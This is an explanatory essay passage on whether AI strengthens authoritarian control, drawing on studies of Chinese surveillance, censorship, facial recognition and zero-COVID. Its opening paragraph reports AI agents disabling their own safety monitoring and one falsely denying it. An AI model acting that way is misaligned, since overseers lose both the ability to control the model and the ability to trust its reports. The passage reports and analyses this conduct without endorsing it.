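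Monitoring is the obvious safeguard, but AI agents have interfered with it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence, with the agents removing whatever kept them from finishing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents probably were not protecting themselves, as a Soviet director would have been, but the effect is the same for people who rely on the monitoring, because the information they receive no longer shows what is going on.

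OpenAI found out because it had people and systems checking its agents, and it then published what it found. An authoritarian government could also check its AI agents, but the agency in charge of them would have the same reasons as any other agency to keep bad news from the leadership.

### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In one of their examples, AI may discover drugs much faster, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. The equivalent in a government office is a permit that AI prepares in ten minutes but that then waits three weeks for a signature.

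They also describe a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the result and open-ended tasks where it cannot. Computers can check much routine government work, such as whether a form is complete or a call went to the right office, and Chinese cities report success with this kind of work. Deciding whether a town needs another chemical plant is open-ended, and officials' power lies mostly in such decisions. Models are improving fast enough that the gap could close sooner than governments expect, but someone would still have to decide to give the model's judgement authority.

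Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and they ask which ones people could remove. A determined ruler could ask the same about the requirement for an official's signature. So far China's regulators have kept it. Their guidelines give AI a "supportive" role in government and require human review or other checks where a model serves the public. These rules are sensible while models still make things up, and they also leave officials with their power of approval.

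The rule may not last. The same guidelines encourage offices to experiment with AI agents, and in December 2025 the state academy and Peking University reported that government AI agents were moving from trials to large-scale use. They defined these agents as systems that can make decisions independently and carry them out. An office that uses such agents but still requires an official to sign each decision could drop that requirement with a one-line order, leaving the official with little bargaining power.

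## Does AI let a ruler control society from the centre?

Officials might resist an AI system that inspects their own work, but they have little reason to resist one that inspects residents. People call both "control from the centre", and they also use the phrase for managing an economy and for preventing opposition.

Planners managing an economy need accurate figures about stocks, capacity and wants from millions of people, many of whom benefit from misreporting them. Police trying to prevent opposition need to identify its organisers, who are few and whose faces a camera can record without their cooperation. The police can also tolerate far more errors than planners can, because the harm from a wrongful arrest falls mostly on the person arrested, who has no independent court to turn to.

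OGAS was a plan for managing the economy, and its failure is weak evidence about whether AI could help a ruler suppress opposition. The KGB, the Soviet security police, kept organised opposition small for decades with informers, paper files and the power to end a career or send someone to a camp. Repression also avoids most of the obstacles that stopped OGAS, because it mainly serves the security service and takes no powers away from the economic ministries. Politically, it is closer to air defence, where Soviet computing worked.

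### Harari's argument

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari expects AI to help rulers process information and make decisions centrally. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century, nobody at the centre could process so much information quickly, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one.

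He argues that machine learning changes this because programs learn better from more data. A government that put everything about a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. The old handicap of dictatorships might then become their "decisive advantage".

His most convincing example is a state that would gain a great lead in genetics by ordering everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records. People cannot change their DNA sequence to suit the state. The argument fits the Soviet economy less well, because Gosplan's figures were often false as well as too numerous to process.

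Harari also imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that would detect anger when they looked at a picture of Kim Jong Un. The same essay describes a real failure of such a system. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him and released him when they realised the mistake.

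He has since become less sure that dictators will benefit. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, a review of his later book of that name, describes his view that democracies have institutions that correct one another, which a state with a single information hub lacks. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one person.

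### Facial recognition and protest in China

The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether AI helps a government prevent protest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang asked for a system covering at least 30 million people.

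The economists found that unrest led the police to buy more, mostly in the following quarter, with little increase beforehand. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, purchases then rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Places that protest more might differ in other ways, so the economists also used the weather, since thunder or poor visibility can change whether people gather. Unrest that they could attribute to the weather also led to more purchases. The police bought more cameras too, and a year later they were hiring fewer officers, with a larger share of the new hires in desk jobs.

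Finding out whether the equipment worked was harder. Restless places buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly the same kind of weather affected places with more and less equipment already in stock. Leaving out the smaller terms, their main estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *A*

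Where police had an average amount of facial recognition, a rise of one standard deviation in how favourable the weather was to protest raised unrest by 0.92. Where they had one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was about half when the police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services.

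The estimated reduction of a quarter is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. The measure of unrest comes from news reports, so a police force that kept protests out of the news would seem to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them, so censorship is a less likely explanation. They also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

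The firms also gained. Within two years of a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Government data help to explain this, because a firm can use what it learns from police video to make software for shops. The Soviet Defence Ministry refused to share even its network with civilian economists, whereas in China spending on repression has helped a civilian industry, which then has better products to sell to the police.

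### What police and censors use now

Those contracts date from before today's language models. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the Chinese Communist Party using such models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The institute's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against human rights violations in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The model described people "holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

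Private companies do much of this work. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a 2026 paper on how information control reaches language models, the state sets political limits, and companies turn them into working rules for their own products. Nathan Law (2026) gives an example in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", and the message never arrived.

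Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist in exile, writes that software scans posts but people still make the final decision in doubtful cases. He also doubts that AI has made control much cheaper. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

Demand for such systems is growing. A Chinese law on ethnic unity that took effect in summer 2026 requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to teach their children ideas that harm ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply the labour to enforce rules this broad. In a RAND report, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) finds that the Party relies increasingly on AI in policing and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities while it removes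 old ones.

There is much less evidence that the systems work as advertised. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment expo in Beijing showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". A camera can estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, but nobody has shown that it can detect a motive. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, credits AI as a main reason criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025. But crime has many causes, the police compile the figures, and a fall in crime would not show that AI prevents opposition.

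### Exporting control

Other governments can buy these tools. Bruce Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) quotes a summary of the ASPI report that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Law describes leaked documents about censorship equipment that Chinese suppliers sold abroad. The equipment's software monitors network traffic and scores users for suspicious behaviour, and analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Speakers at an event held by NED, an American foundation that promotes democracy, said that low prices made Chinese products attractive to governments with authoritarian leanings, and that Beijing was also trying to shape international technical standards.

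*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even without any sale, state-controlled media affect what models say by shaping the text that developers train them on. In an audit using 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in their main languages than in English (Fortune, 2026). The audit included models as old as GPT-3.5, but Waight and Yang write that the study's findings held when the team repeated its tests for publication.

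This is useful to a ruler in dealing with other countries, but it is a problem at home, because an official who asked such a model what the public thinks of the government might get back the government's own propaganda in a more persuasive form.

### The dictator's information problem

People who fear the state hide what they think of it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification", and it leaves the ruler as uninformed as everyone else. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that authoritarian rulers want to know how discontented people are, but also want to stop discontented people from finding one another. They can hardly do both, because the censorship that keeps discontented people apart also makes it harder for the ruler to see how discontented they are. Some governments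 therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that machine learning would worsen the false reporting that misleads authoritarian rulers. Officials adjust figures that affect their careers, so a program trained on those figures learns the distortions and can add its own. For example, if a program sends more police to a district because of past arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the program will rate the district as even more dangerous. Such an error is more likely to keep growing in an authoritarian state than in a democracy, where residents can complain to a newspaper or a court.

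Farrell wrote the essay partly as an answer to Harari, and he later called its arguments "plausibility claims". Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* has since tested a closely related argument. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The more repression there was, the less accurately AI could identify what a censor would want to remove, and it did worst during political crises. Citizens had already stopped writing the kind of post the model needed to learn from. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where writers had not censored themselves, improved accuracy considerably.

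That last result weakens the conclusion for current systems. Modern language models learn from text from around the world, including uncensored Chinese writing, so they have some of the data Yang's model lacked. Law replies that the coded jokes people use on Weibo differ from political talk on foreign sites, and that studies have found imported data cannot fully close the gap. Censors may always be a little late to catch new jokes, but a model that can work out an unfamiliar pun from its context should be late less often than the one Yang tested.

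Detecting a forbidden opinion is also easier than measuring how many people hold it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a review of research on authoritarian control, notes that a government that censors too much has to rely on its regional officials or security services for information about the public, and they can exploit that reliance to advance their own interests. Soviet planners depended on enterprise directors in much the same way. China avoids part of the problem by letting people criticise many things online, which shows the centre where local government is failing, while suppressing anything that might bring people together against the state.

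### False alarms

Prediction has a further difficulty, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). Suppose one person in 10,000 is organising against the government, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else. In a city of a million, it will flag 99 of the 100 organisers, along with 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags will be an organiser.

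If the police act on every alert, they harass thousands of loyal citizens and give them a grievance, but if they require stronger evidence for an alert, they miss more of the organisers. A second check of the same accuracy would leave 98 organisers and about 100 other people under suspicion. Reading 10,000 files used to take a building full of officers, and AI agents could do it in an afternoon. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they conclude that no amount of processing power can change the trade-off. The second check helps much less if it uses the same data as the first, since a phone that happened to be near a meeting would look suspicious both times.

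Their other main point holds up better. AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already have on file, but much worse at picking out future opponents from millions of ordinary people. Facial recognition, which Beraja and colleagues studied, confirms identities. People also change their habits to avoid being picked out, for example by leaving their phones at home. And local officials may hide alerts or invent them, depending on whether they are under pressure to show stability or vigilance.

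### The end of zero-COVID

For nearly three years China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and a phone app called Health Code. The app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which determined whether they could travel, enter a building or leave home. The government had a more detailed daily record of its citizens' movements than the Soviet leadership ever had.

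Officials were soon using the app for other purposes. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Their codes turned red although they were not infected, which stopped them from travelling. The abuse came to light through angry depositors rather than through the system, and the city punished five officials after a public outcry.

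That October somebody hung banners on a bridge in Beijing that denounced the surveillance state and called for the removal of the "dictator". On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them. Protests broke out in several cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to filter. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, and state media, which had talked of a "people's war" against the virus, now said the virus had weakened. The authorities also detained or put pressure on some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

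The episode counts against Harari's stronger claim, because the centre had an enormous amount of data in one place and still kept the policy until people protested in the streets. The episode does fit the narrower finding of *AI-tocracy*, since equipment that makes protest less likely on average can still fail when the whole country has the same grievance. After the protests, the state could return to finding particular people, a task that suits surveillance.

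The end of China's zero-Covid policy supports Farrell and colleagues only in part. The app recorded infections and compliance, but neither shows how long people will put up with being locked in. Anastasopoulos and Lian see the sudden reversal as typical of a government that tightens control until the policy collapses. But outsiders cannot tell how much the leaders knew, and the leaders may have known about the anger and kept the policy anyway because Xi had staked his reputation on it. By December the virus was also spreading faster than lockdowns could contain, and the economy was suffering, so they might have ended the policy even without the protests.

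After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Many women kept breaking the rules, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The cameras mattered less to the government's survival than security forces willing to fire. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by shooting protesters, possibly killing more than 30,000.

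### Knowing who is angry and knowing why

The two cases are compatible, because stopping a protest and understanding it require different information. A camera can identify protesters, but it cannot record that they came because a factory had not paid them. Local governments in the *AI-tocracy* data bought facial-recognition systems after unrest. If these systems prevented some later protests, the leadership also lost a way to learn about problems such as unpaid wages or seized land.

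Rulers have other sources of information, and AI improves some of them. A model can sort millions of calls to a city hotline and show which districts have the worst drains. Invoices and sensors provide a good deal of economic information without anyone having to volunteer it. Speakers at the NED event said that the authorities had compromised many of the private connections people use to reach blocked foreign websites, which lets officials see what users read when they think nobody is watching. Private conversations with chatbots could be even more revealing, at least until users learned that officials had access to them.

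These sources are good at showing complaints that people feel safe making and things they do without knowing who is watching. They are worst at showing how many people would turn against the government if they thought others would join them, which is what a ruler most needs to know. Farrell's example is East Germany, where hidden discontent came into the open within weeks in 1989, even though the secret police, the Stasi, had files on millions of citizens.

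A government can last a long time without knowing what its people think. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and survived a famine, the Cultural Revolution and the protests of 1989 without any reliable measure of public opinion. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that the party's control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that reach into daily life. Cameras and language models extend the reach of these people, but for now the state still needs them to enforce its control in person.
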